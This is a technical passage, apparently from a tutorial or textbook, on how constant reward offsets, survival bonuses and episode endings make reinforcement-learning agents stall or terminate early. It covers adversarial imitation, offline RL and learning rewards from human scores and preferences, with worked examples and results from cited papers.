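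The same problem can occur in tasks other than walking. In one task from *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, a robot hand must turn a cube to a target orientation and receives a constant healthy bonus as long as it holds the cube. A hand that grips the cube tightly and never turns it collects the entire bonus, so the rotation reward has to be large enough to justify the risk of dropping the cube.

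Designers can make an agent stand still by overcorrecting for early termination. If an untrained agent throws itself to the ground, raising the survival bonus until the total reward per step is just above zero solves the problem. Raising it further only increases the reward the agent loses by falling.

### Setting negative totals to zero

Some programs replace any negative total reward for a step with 0 instead of adding a bonus. *SafeExplorer* does this for a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot. The floor also removes any incentive to end an episode early, however large the individual penalties are. The program also has an optional termination penalty, set to 0 in the main experiments.

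Unlike a constant offset, a floor on each step's reward can change the best policy even if all episodes have the same length. Suppose one way of walking gives 0.2 on every step, while a more violent one alternates between +1 and −3. Over two steps, the first gives 0.4 and the second −2. With a floor at zero, the second gives 1, so the agent should choose it instead.

The floor can also leave the agent with no signal that it is improving. If its penalties total −5 on most steps early in training, reducing them to −2 doesn't change its reward. A designer should record how often the floor applies. If it still applies on a large share of steps late in training, the penalties are too large. The designer also has to add any penalty for falling after applying the floor, because otherwise the floor removes it.

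### Auditing a reward that is already in use

**Plot episode length beside the success rate.** Either curve alone can be misleading, but the combination usually shows what the agent has learned.

| Episode length | Success rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls | rises | the agent is learning the task |
| falls | falls or stays near zero | early termination |
| rises to the time limit | falls or stays near zero | stalling |

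The success rate for a survival task has to measure the actual task, such as the distance walked, because a robot that stands still survives every time. Counting each type of ending separately also helps, because a fall and a walk off the edge of the terrain may end an episode equally quickly.

Retraining with the step reward set to zero, half its current value and twice its current value shows whether the behavior depends on it. The best policy's discounted lifetime can't fall as the step reward rises. If the trained policies' discounted lifetimes fall by more than chance would explain, training hasn't found the best policies, and the comparison is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

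Testing an offset on saved policies takes less compute than retraining. Each policy can be run to record its average discounted return V and discounted lifetime L. Suppose a walking policy has V = 120 and L = 60, and a standing policy has V = 90 and L = 99. They tie at an offset of (120 − 90)/(99 − 60), or about 0.77, so raising the survival bonus by more than that makes standing better. This test covers only the saved policies, and retraining may produce a new one.

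A designer can test the effect of a constant by training an agent on it alone, with every other reward set to zero, including the exit rewards, and the conditions that end an episode unchanged. If the constant is negative, the agent learns the fastest exit it can find, often one the designer hadn't listed. If it is positive, the agent learns the easiest way to survive. If this agent scores nearly as well on the full reward as one trained for the task, most of what an agent learns from the full reward comes from the constant. The test is also useful for learned rewards, since an agent can learn to survive even from an untrained reward model if the model's output is always positive.

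A designer can check a step penalty or survival bonus without training an agent by adding up the rewards by hand for three possible episodes: a crash, an idle episode and a success. The success should have the highest return, followed by the idle episode and then the crash.

Knox and colleagues applied this check to published research on autonomous driving. They surveyed 19 publications and examined ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information to estimate the returns. For each of the nine, they compared an episode in which the car drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination with one in which it stayed parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return, and the other two ranked the episodes correctly. The calculations used no discounting, although nearly all the papers trained their agents with it.

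This error is easy to make when a car is rewarded for progress. Suppose it gets 1 per meter on a 1,000-meter trip and loses 100 for a collision. Crashing halfway gives 500 − 100 = 400, while staying parked gives 0. The collision penalty must exceed 500 for that crash to score lower than staying parked, and a per-second penalty on the parked car would raise that threshold further.

A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still favor unsafe driving. For the two reward functions that ranked them correctly, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked had a higher return. The other seven set no such limit, because they give even a certain crash a higher return than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine gives driving a higher return than staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for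 drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, so real safety standards don't apply to it.

In the example above, if staying parked is worth 0, the collision penalty has to equal the reward for driving the distance that the designer will accept between collisions. If the designer accepts one collision per 100,000 kilometers and the reward is 1 per meter, the penalty has to be 100 million. Few learning programs could handle a penalty that large from the start, which is why the gradual increase matters.

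The survey also suggests why such errors persist. All eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Rewards tuned this way can depend on the learning method and the length of training. If training ends before the agent discovers that crashing would increase its return, its behavior won't reveal the error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the criticism that driving research gives too little attention to reward design, but bases that judgment on earlier work.

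An outsider needs a complete description of the task to run these checks: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in detail and found that only one described all four thoroughly. For the other nine, they had to get the missing details from the researchers.

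## Rewards learned from demonstrations

A designer can also let a program learn the reward from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of an expert (a person or another program) doing the task. This helps with tasks such as driving or handling objects, where good behavior is easier to show than to score. But most methods learn rewards only for the steps before the end and leave the absorbing state's reward at zero. The level of the learned rewards relative to that zero, which nobody chose, can then determine whether the agent finishes the task, stalls or ends the episode early.

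The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioral cloning*, which trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each state, without using a reward. Small errors can take the agent into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where its predictions are worse. An agent with a learned reward can practice in such states and learn to recover.

### Turning a classifier into a reward

In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), the model for many later methods. It trains a classifier, D, alongside the agent. Given a state and an action, D outputs the probability that the step came from the expert. In each training cycle, the agent acts, the classifier learns to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent then learns from a reward that rises with D's output. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the classifier can't distinguish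 their steps, and D outputs 0.5.

Researchers commonly use one of three formulas for the reward. The table gives their values with natural logarithms.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Each formula gives a higher reward to steps that look more like the expert's. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every further step adds to the return, however little it resembles the expert's. The reward log D is always negative, so every further step lowers the return. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the resulting stalling *survival bias* and the resulting early termination *termination bias*. At any value of D, −log(1 − D) is at least 1.39 higher than log D, so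 replacing one with the other has much the same effect as a large offset.

The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative, but it starts out negative because a classifier easily recognizes the steps of an untrained agent. If D is 0.1 on most of those steps, the agent receives about −2.2 per step, so it gets a higher return by ending the episode early than by continuing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which uses this reward.

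### A loop with a higher return than the demonstration

Kostrikov and colleagues show how the positive reward fails in a task with three states. The agent starts in state 1, where its only move is to state 2. From state 2 it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to state 1. The expert goes straight to the goal, while the agent goes back once before finishing:

- **Expert:** 1 → 2 → goal
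- **Agent:** 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → goal

Let a be the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2, and b the reward for moving to the goal. The expert never moves back, so a fully trained classifier gives that move a D of 0 and hence a reward of 0. The expert's route then has a return of a + γb, and the loop has a return of a + γ²a + γ³b. The expert's route is better only if

**a < b(1 − γ²)/γ**

For γ = 0.99, a has to be less than about 0.02 of b.

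A fully trained classifier's output, D, is a step's frequency in the expert's data divided by the sum of its frequencies in the expert's and the agent's data. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both, so its D is 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. With the reward −log(1 − D), a is 0.69 and b is 1.10. The paper gives these rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms, but the ratio a/b is 0.63 in any base, about thirty times the limit. The loop returns 2.44 and the expert's route returns 1.78. The expert's route would be better only if γ were below about 0.73.

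Retraining the classifier as the agent changes hardly helps. If the agent loops back k times per episode, the move to the goal becomes rarer in its data, and b rises to log(k + 2) while a stays at 0.69. At k = 1000, a is still 10% of b. The agent would have to loop about 10¹⁵ times per episode before finishing became the better choice.

Jena and colleagues derive a similar result for an idealized classifier that gives the same positive reward to every expert action and 0 to everything else. An agent one step from the goal then earns more by alternating forever between wrong and right actions than by reaching the goal if γ is at least 0.618. Most training uses a much higher γ. The threshold doesn't depend on the length of the route, and it follows from the formula above with a = b.

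### Scores without demonstrations

In a survival task, a positive reward can make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with the classifier's output fixed at 0.5, so the agent received 0.69 on every step, whatever it did. Without using any demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioral cloning. Hopper's survival bonus is 1 per step and episodes stop after 1,000 steps, so a robot that only kept its balance would get about the same score.

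The positive reward failed in tasks where success ended the episode. A simulated Kuka robot arm faced three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and another was to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. When the reward was −log(1 − D) during the episode and zero after it ended, the agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrations.

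### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) fixes this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state. When an expert or agent episode really ends, rather than being cut off, the program adds one more step to the record, from the absorbing state to itself. It marks this state with an extra classifier input that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

The classifier can then learn from the data whether to reward or penalize ending the episode. In the arm tasks, the expert always finishes and an untrained agent rarely does, so D is high in the absorbing state and the agent receives a high reward at every step after it finishes. A hopping expert rarely falls, while an untrained agent falls in almost every episode, so D is low in the absorbing state and the agent receives a low reward at every step after it falls.

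If the absorbing state's reward is r_A, ending the episode adds γr_A/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step. Suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state of the three-state task, so r_A is 0.69 under the positive formula. With γ = 0.99, moving from state 2 to the goal now gives a return of 69.7, compared with 34.5 for looping forever, so the agent should finish. With a learned reward for the absorbing state, DAC quickly learned the arm tasks, even though the human demonstrations were noisy.

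Jena and colleagues object that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. If opening any door ends the episode but only the red door counts as success, the agent gets the absorbing state's reward for opening the wrong door too. In the calculation above, that reward accounts for 98% of the value of finishing, so how the classifier scores the last step hardly matters. They also say that some programs don't let users add a state to the environment.

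### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues propose the reward log D − log(1 − D) and leave the absorbing state's reward at zero. Their argument again uses an idealized classifier, which now gives R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent one step from the goal gets R for finishing. If it alternates between wrong and right actions instead, it gets −R + γR − γ²R + …, which is negative, so it should finish.

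This argument works for an agent that can already follow the expert. An untrained agent that matches the expert on 30% of its steps averages −0.4R per step, so it gets a higher return by ending the episode any way it can.

The experiments used five small grid worlds. Episodes in *Empty* and *DoorKey* end only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, episodes also end in failure if the agent opens a door of the wrong color (*GoToDoor*), opens the blue door before the red one (*RedBlueDoors*), or steps into lava (*DistShift*). The demonstrations were 1,000 episodes from a trained agent, each about ten steps long. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes from three training runs.

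| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −log(1 − D), D fixed at 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With −log(1 − D), episodes always ran to the time limit, which confirms that the agents were stalling. A constant penalty solved *Empty* perfectly, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. In *GoToDoor* it sent the agent to the nearest of four doors, which is the red one a quarter of the time. (The text of the paper gives a success rate of 25% for this case, not the 38% in its table.)

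These results are strong evidence against the positive reward in tasks that end in success. They are weaker evidence for preferring log D − log(1 − D) to log D, since the results for the two differ by only a few episodes out of 60 in *GoToDoor* and *RedBlueDoors*. DAC did worst where the wrong ending was easiest to reach, which is consistent with the objection to a shared absorbing state. But the researchers tested their own version of DAC, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

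The ranking reverses when ending the episode means failure. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five demonstrations each. The table gives results for five of the formulas, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's score.

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
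|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| log D | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| D | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| e^D | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The choice of formula hardly matters in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. In the other four tasks, the robot can end the episode by falling, and both formulas that allow negative rewards do badly. One of them, log D − log(1 − D), may fail because nearly all of its rewards are negative at the start of training.

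A positive reward can also be too high. The reward D lies between 0 and 1 and works in every task, while e^D lies between 1 and 2.72 and fails on Ant. The two differ mainly by an offset of about 1. Wang and Li suspect that e^D harms early learning because the agent gets at least 1 even for steps that look nothing like the expert's.

They conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought. But none of their six tasks resembles the arm tasks or grid worlds, where the agent has to end the episode quickly to succeed, so they had little chance of finding the bias. The learning algorithm also matters. When they switched algorithms, log D − log(1 − D) succeeded on BipedalWalker, while log D still failed.

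### What an ending reveals about the task

The documentation for imitation, a software library that implements GAIL and AIRL, goes further and warns that episodes of varying length make comparisons between methods deeply misleading. The task's designer chooses when an episode ends, and that choice contains information about the reward. In two popular test tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a mountain, a method only has to learn the *sign* of the reward. If it's positive, the agent keeps the pole up, and if it's negative, the agent gets the car to the top.

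A method that happens to favor the right reward sign can therefore beat an unbiased one without learning more from the demonstrations. According to the documentation, learning a reward for the absorbing state lets all methods use the information in episode endings equally well, but doesn't solve this problem.

The library therefore stops with an error by default if a user tries to run GAIL, AIRL or its method for learning rewards from human preferences on episodes of varying length. Behavioral cloning is exempt because it works with single steps. Users can override the error with the "allow_variable_horizon" setting. According to the documentation, this is acceptable for studying the bias itself, for checking that the software runs, and for tasks in which the ending reveals little of what the agent has to learn. Its example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end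 if it falls over.

Most tasks are easy to convert to a fixed length, but the agent then spends part of its training in situations where its actions no longer matter.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Episode endings in recorded data can also reveal the task. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and rewards, without acting during training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several Hopper data sets, agents trained on wrong rewards stayed upright longer than agents that cloned the recorded behavior, and some scored higher than agents trained on the true rewards.

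Many offline algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences are missing from the data. The recording stops when a robot falls, so a pessimistic agent avoids the points where recordings end and copies the longest ones, which on Hopper are usually the best. Pessimism therefore acts like a large penalty for ending the episode, even if every recorded reward is zero.

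The effect depends on how the program treats the end of an episode. When Li and colleagues trained agents with wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, they removed the steps that ended an episode, so the data no longer showed that a fall leads to an absorbing state worth zero. With the rewards multiplied by −1, that value of zero could have made falling look attractive.

They ran a similar test on 15 robot-arm tasks in which success ends the episode. They treated successful recordings as continuing forever and cut off failures after 500 steps, so the successful recordings were again the longest. Two algorithms with provable pessimism generally did at least as well as behavioral cloning, whatever the rewards.

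Agents trained with wrong rewards did much worse when an episode's length did not indicate its quality. All HalfCheetah recordings have 1,000 steps, and these agents mostly did no better on that task than the recorded behavior or a policy cloned from it. They also had trouble with data from many different policies, where both good and bad behavior could stay within the recordings. CQL, one of the less pessimistic algorithms, failed almost completely on Walker2d. Li and colleagues recommend also testing every offline algorithm with wrong rewards, to see how much of its score comes from the data alone.

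### How methods from 2025 and 2026 treat the end

The positive reward is still in use. A 2025 survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, gives −log(1 − D) as GAIL's reward and notes that this reward rises steeply as D approaches 1, which makes training unstable. One remedy it describes is to cap the reward, but this doesn't affect survival bias because the lowest possible reward is still 0.

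Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, search automatically for better reward formulas. A language model combines existing formulas into new ones, and the program trains an agent with each new one and keeps the formulas whose agents behave most like the expert. The researchers fix every episode at 1,000 steps for simulated robots, but let the length vary for a set of small video games because fixing it made the agents much worse.

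Chirra and colleagues ran the search on one of these games, a version of Space Invaders, where −log(1 − D) was the best of the four starting formulas. The formula they found did better than the older ones on the remaining games and on the robot tasks. In the games, some of that advantage may come from the information in the episode endings, a risk noted in the library's documentation.

Other recent work explicitly sets the value of an episode's end. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) train a drone to fly fast among obstacles, building on LS-IQ, a method that learns values directly, without a separate classifier. LS-IQ gives the absorbing state a reward of +2 after the expert's episodes and −2 after the agent's. With these values, the drone received high rewards at the end of an episode even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle, so the researchers lowered the +2 to 0. With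 γ = 0.99, this would reduce the value of an expert's ending from 200 to 0 and leave the agent's at −200.

They also calculated the absorbing state's value directly as r_A/(1 − γ), because estimating it step by step was unstable. Kostrikov and colleagues had found the direct calculation much less stable in their method. In simulated flights toward a goal 60 meters away, the average distance flown rose from 40 to 64 meters in the sparsest forest and from 19 to 40 meters in the densest. Both versions used the same network and settings except for the treatment of endings, so the gain is good evidence that this treatment matters. The test doesn't separate the effect of the new numbers from that of the direct calculation.

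Some researchers choose the sign of the reward to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) improves pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots. The method first trains a small policy by behavioral cloning, then rewards actions according to how probable they are under that policy. Expert actions in familiar states get a positive reward, other actions in those states a negative one, and all actions in unfamiliar states about zero.

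Scherer and colleagues use simulated tasks in which success ends the episode, and they warn that positive rewards would encourage the agent to "stay alive" and never finish. They therefore limit the size of the reward and shift it so that it is always negative. This negative offset suits tasks in which the agent can end the episode only by succeeding.

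## Rewards learned from human judgments

People can also teach an agent by judging what it does. This helps when a task is hard to demonstrate. For example, most people can recognize a good backflip by a one-legged robot, even if they couldn't steer the robot through one. A person can score the agent's actions as it works or choose the better of two recordings. Scores tend to be too positive for tasks that end in success, while choices often don't determine the offset.

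### Trainers who reward more than they punish

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone let people train an agent with two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1. Pressing a key faster gave a stronger signal. A program learned to predict the trainer's reward for each action in each state, and the agent used those predictions as its reward function.

Trainers give mostly positive reward, even to agents that perform badly. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone later checked the records of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a car up a mountain. Positive reward outweighed negative reward for 45 of these trainers and equaled it for the other. Even the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines per game received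 more positive than negative reward.

This matters if the agent can return to a state it has already visited. Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a *positive circuit*. With γ = 1, any positive circuit makes stalling the best policy.

Discounting reduces the problem. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.5 on every step, whether it is moving in a circuit or heading to the goal. The extra reward at the goal then has to exceed 0.5γ/(1 − γ), by the formula for the stalling bound. This is 1.2 for γ = 0.7, 4.5 for γ = 0.9 and 49.5 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to press the reward key about fifty extra times when the agent reaches the goal.

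Earlier researchers had mostly avoided positive circuits without identifying them. Knox and Stone found that discount factors were unusually low in projects that used human reward, typically between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second later had a weight of 0.13.

### Two tests in tasks that end at a goal

The first test used reward functions that 19 people produced while teaching the mountain-car task. Knox and Stone trained new agents on each function with discount factors from 0 to 1, stopping any episode that lasted 400 steps. With γ = 1, all 19 functions led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents often did well early in training, then got worse as they learned to collect more reward. Under all 19 functions, agents collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were succeeding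 at the task the rewards defined.

These trainers had taught an agent with γ = 0, which considers only the next reward, and they might have scored a far-sighted agent differently. So in the second test, 42 people each trained an agent that already used the discount factor under study. The task was a grid of 30 squares where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Training stopped after the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

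Success fell as the discount factor rose. The paper's significance tests imply that the agent reached the goal all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The groups are small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some trainers adapted. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward functions contained at least one positive circuit. (A later paper, Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, gives this share as 66.7% instead of 83.3%. The original paper reports 66.7% as the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward, so the later one may have confused the two.)

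About half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward also created a positive circuit. A single loop with net positive reward is enough to create one, even if the trainer punishes the agent everywhere else. The seven trainers who didn't create one all gave less than 0.63 units of reward per unit of punishment.

### Sending the agent back to the start

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task with 107 trainers. When the agent reached the goal, the program treated its return to the start as an ordinary move, so later rewards still counted.

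When the task continued after the agent reached the goal, 19 of 23 trainers got the agent there five times within 300 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did, compared with 5 of 10 when the episode ended at the goal. At γ = 1, 12 of 23 did, compared with 1 of 7, though comparing undiscounted returns makes little sense in a task that never ends. The two experiments recruited different people at different times, so the comparison between them is not exact. But the association between positive reward and failure also disappeared in the continuing task, where successful agents tended to receive more positive reward.

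Knox and Stone point out that this treatment effectively gives the absorbing state the value of starting again. They rejected the simpler remedy of making every reward negative, because the trainer could then no longer mark an ending as a failure.

Setting γ to 0 also removes positive circuits, but the trainer then has to teach every move, whereas a far-sighted agent can learn where the goal is and work out the moves itself. To test this, Knox and Stone placed the successfully trained agents on ten squares off the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When they then blocked the usual route near the goal, 9 of these 19 agents found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at γ = 0 or 0.7.

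### Why restarts don't always help

The agent in these experiments could update the value of every square about 40 times per step. Updating every state that often is impractical in a large task, where most learning programs concentrate on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone tested such a program on the same continuing grid with γ = 0.99, the median number of steps before the agent first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250.

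They suspect that positive reward is again the cause. All value estimates start at 0, and updates with positive rewards raise them. Squares near the agent get higher estimates than distant squares, which are updated less, so the agent stays where it is. It never gets close enough to the goal for the trainer to reward it there. The offset doesn't change the best policy in this task, but it prevents the agent from finding that policy.

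High initial estimates would encourage exploration, as they do for an agent that learns from a goal reward. But with a human trainer, the agent would keep trying actions that the trainer had just punished, and would seem unable to learn.

With local updates, a continuing task was no longer clearly better than an episodic one, though it may have made good behavior more stable. Of the agents that completed the route in the fewest possible moves during their first five episodes, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. With so few agents, this difference could be due to chance.

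The last experiment added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. Trainers could no longer succeed by punishing every step, since that would make the pit the quickest way to end the episode. The continuing version with full updates again did best. In the episodic version, however, the agent with local updates did better than the one with full updates. A better optimizer can do worse at its task when the reward function favors stalling, and Knox and Stone suggest that the agent with local updates was less likely to find the positive circuits.

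A continuing version also helped in the mountain-car task, shortening episodes by about 153 steps on average at γ = 0.99, but performance remained much worse than at lower discount factors. Knox and Stone therefore recommend low discount factors for practical use with human reward, and continuing tasks for research on far-sighted agents.

### Choosing between two clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to watch pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip instead of scoring them. The program then fit a reward function that predicted these choices. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips.

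The standard model assumes that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If the totals are S₁ and S₂, the probability of choosing the first clip is

P(first) = 1/(1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

The probability is the *logistic function* of the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

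Adding c to every reward changes the totals of clips with n₁ and n₂ steps by cn₁ and cn₂, so the difference becomes

S₁ − S₂ + c(n₁ − n₂)

If both clips have the same length, the last term is zero and every predicted probability stays the same. Discounting within the clips doesn't change this, because both clips still gain the same amount. Comparisons between equal-length clips therefore can't determine the offset, no matter how many of them people make.

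Many reward models add a learned constant to their output as a final step. Training on comparisons between trajectories of equal length provides no signal for adjusting that constant, so it may keep its initial value.

### Three functions with the same fit

The corridor shows what can go wrong. We divide its exit rewards by ten, so the goal is worth +1 and the pit −1. Suppose the program has learned one of three reward functions that differ only by a constant offset. People compare two three-step clips, one of the last three moves to the goal and one of the agent standing still. The lower half of the table gives the value of each policy from the start, with γ = 0.99.

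| | r = −0.1 | r = +0.1 | r = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the goal clip | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Total for the idle clip | −0.3 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Predicted share choosing the goal clip | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Value of walking to the goal | **0.37** | 1.54 | −2.56 |
| Value of standing still forever | −10 | **10** | −60 |
| Value of stepping into the pit | −1.1 | −0.9 | **−1.6** |

All three functions make the same prediction for this pair and for every other pair of equal-length clips recorded before an episode ends. But an agent that maximizes the first goes to the goal, one that maximizes the second stalls, and one that maximizes the third goes into the pit. Testing the functions on new comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal this difference.

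Clips that continue past the end of an episode can reveal the offset. Suppose the agent reaches the goal on the first step of a clip, and the program fills the other two steps with the absorbing state's reward, fixed at 0. The clip's totals under the three functions are then 0.9, 1.1 and 0.4, and the functions predict that 77%, 69% and 90% of people will choose it over the idle clip. Reliably distinguishing 77% from 69% would take over a hundred answers.

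### How the 2017 experiments avoided the problem

Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. They note that this common step is especially appropriate here because the comparisons don't determine the rewards' level.

Normalizing rewards to a mean of zero still applies an offset, and that offset changes with the agent's behavior. Suppose a designer normalized rewards this way in the corridor, with episodes ending at the exits. An agent that always steps into the pit has an average reward of r − 1. Subtracting this average makes standing still worth +1 per step, so the agent should stall. Once it stalls, the average is r, standing still is worth 0 and the goal is worth +1, so the agent should walk to the goal. In this example the changing offset leads to the right behavior, but only after it makes stalling optimal.

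The 2017 experiments didn't depend on this, because the researchers eliminated variable-length episodes. They wanted the agent to learn about the task only from people's choices, not from when episodes ended. For the simulated robots, they replaced rules that ended an episode, such as when the robot fell over, with penalties. For Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended. The game still restarted, but the agent experienced one continuous episode.

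The robots trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true rewards. These results show that learning from comparisons can work when an offset is harmless, but they aren't evidence that a learned reward function would work in a task the agent can end.

Agents can still stall when episodes have a fixed length. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They attribute this to a reward function that captured only part of the task, which a different offset wouldn't have fixed.

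### What people may be judging instead

The choice model assumes that only the rewards inside a clip matter. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and one two-step clip shows the agent approaching the goal while another shows it walking away. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how much the actions in a clip reduce the best return the agent could still achieve. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the agent takes two steps away and needs two more to return.

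According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, if people judge by regret, a program that uses the standard model learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage* instead of a reward function. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse action.

An exact optimal advantage function is safe to use as a reward, because the best route has a total of 0 and every mistake lowers it. But the comparisons still don't determine the offset. In the original corridor, with r = −1 and γ = 1, an offset above 1 would make stalling best, and an offset below −3 would send the agent into the pit. The ordinary reward function has the same limits, because these offsets would put r above 0 or below −4.

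The paper tests adding absorbing-state steps to the clips as a remedy. In 30 random grid worlds with three-step clips, the highest learned score in each state moved closer to 0, as it should, but didn't reach it. The effect on behavior is less clear from the paper. According to the text, the extra steps matter when the agent uses the learned scores as rewards, but the captions give a clear improvement only for an agent that simply picks the action with the highest score.

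The researchers ran a second experiment to find the cause of the remaining errors. Without discounting, an agent avoids the end of the episode if the learned function gives any loop a positive total, and seeks the end if every loop's total is negative. The researchers compared the two uses of the learned scores in 1,080 training runs on small grids. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the best loop's total predicted which use would do better. They conclude that an arbitrary bias toward or away from ending is common even with absorbing-state steps.

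A designer could make the highest score in every state 0 by subtracting a different amount in each state. This removed the difference between the two uses in 90 small grids. But the paper advises against it because, if people *were* judging by total reward, the subtraction could change which policy is best.

Comparing complete episodes avoids having to choose between the two models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) restates that they agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and actions have deterministic outcomes. If such episodes differ in length, the term c(n₁ − n₂) is no longer zero, so people's choices can also determine the offset. However, people have to watch whole episodes instead of clips lasting a second or two.

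### One score for a finished response

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT have used the same choice model. People compare two responses to a prompt, and a program learns to score each response. As *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* explains, training treats a whole response as a single action and ignores what happens later in the conversation. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change which response scores highest.

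The language model still produces its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the training method the paper describes, every token before the last gets a reward of 0, and the last gets the score. If γ = 1 and every response gets a score, the agent receives any constant offset in the score exactly once per episode, so the offset does not change the optimal behavior.

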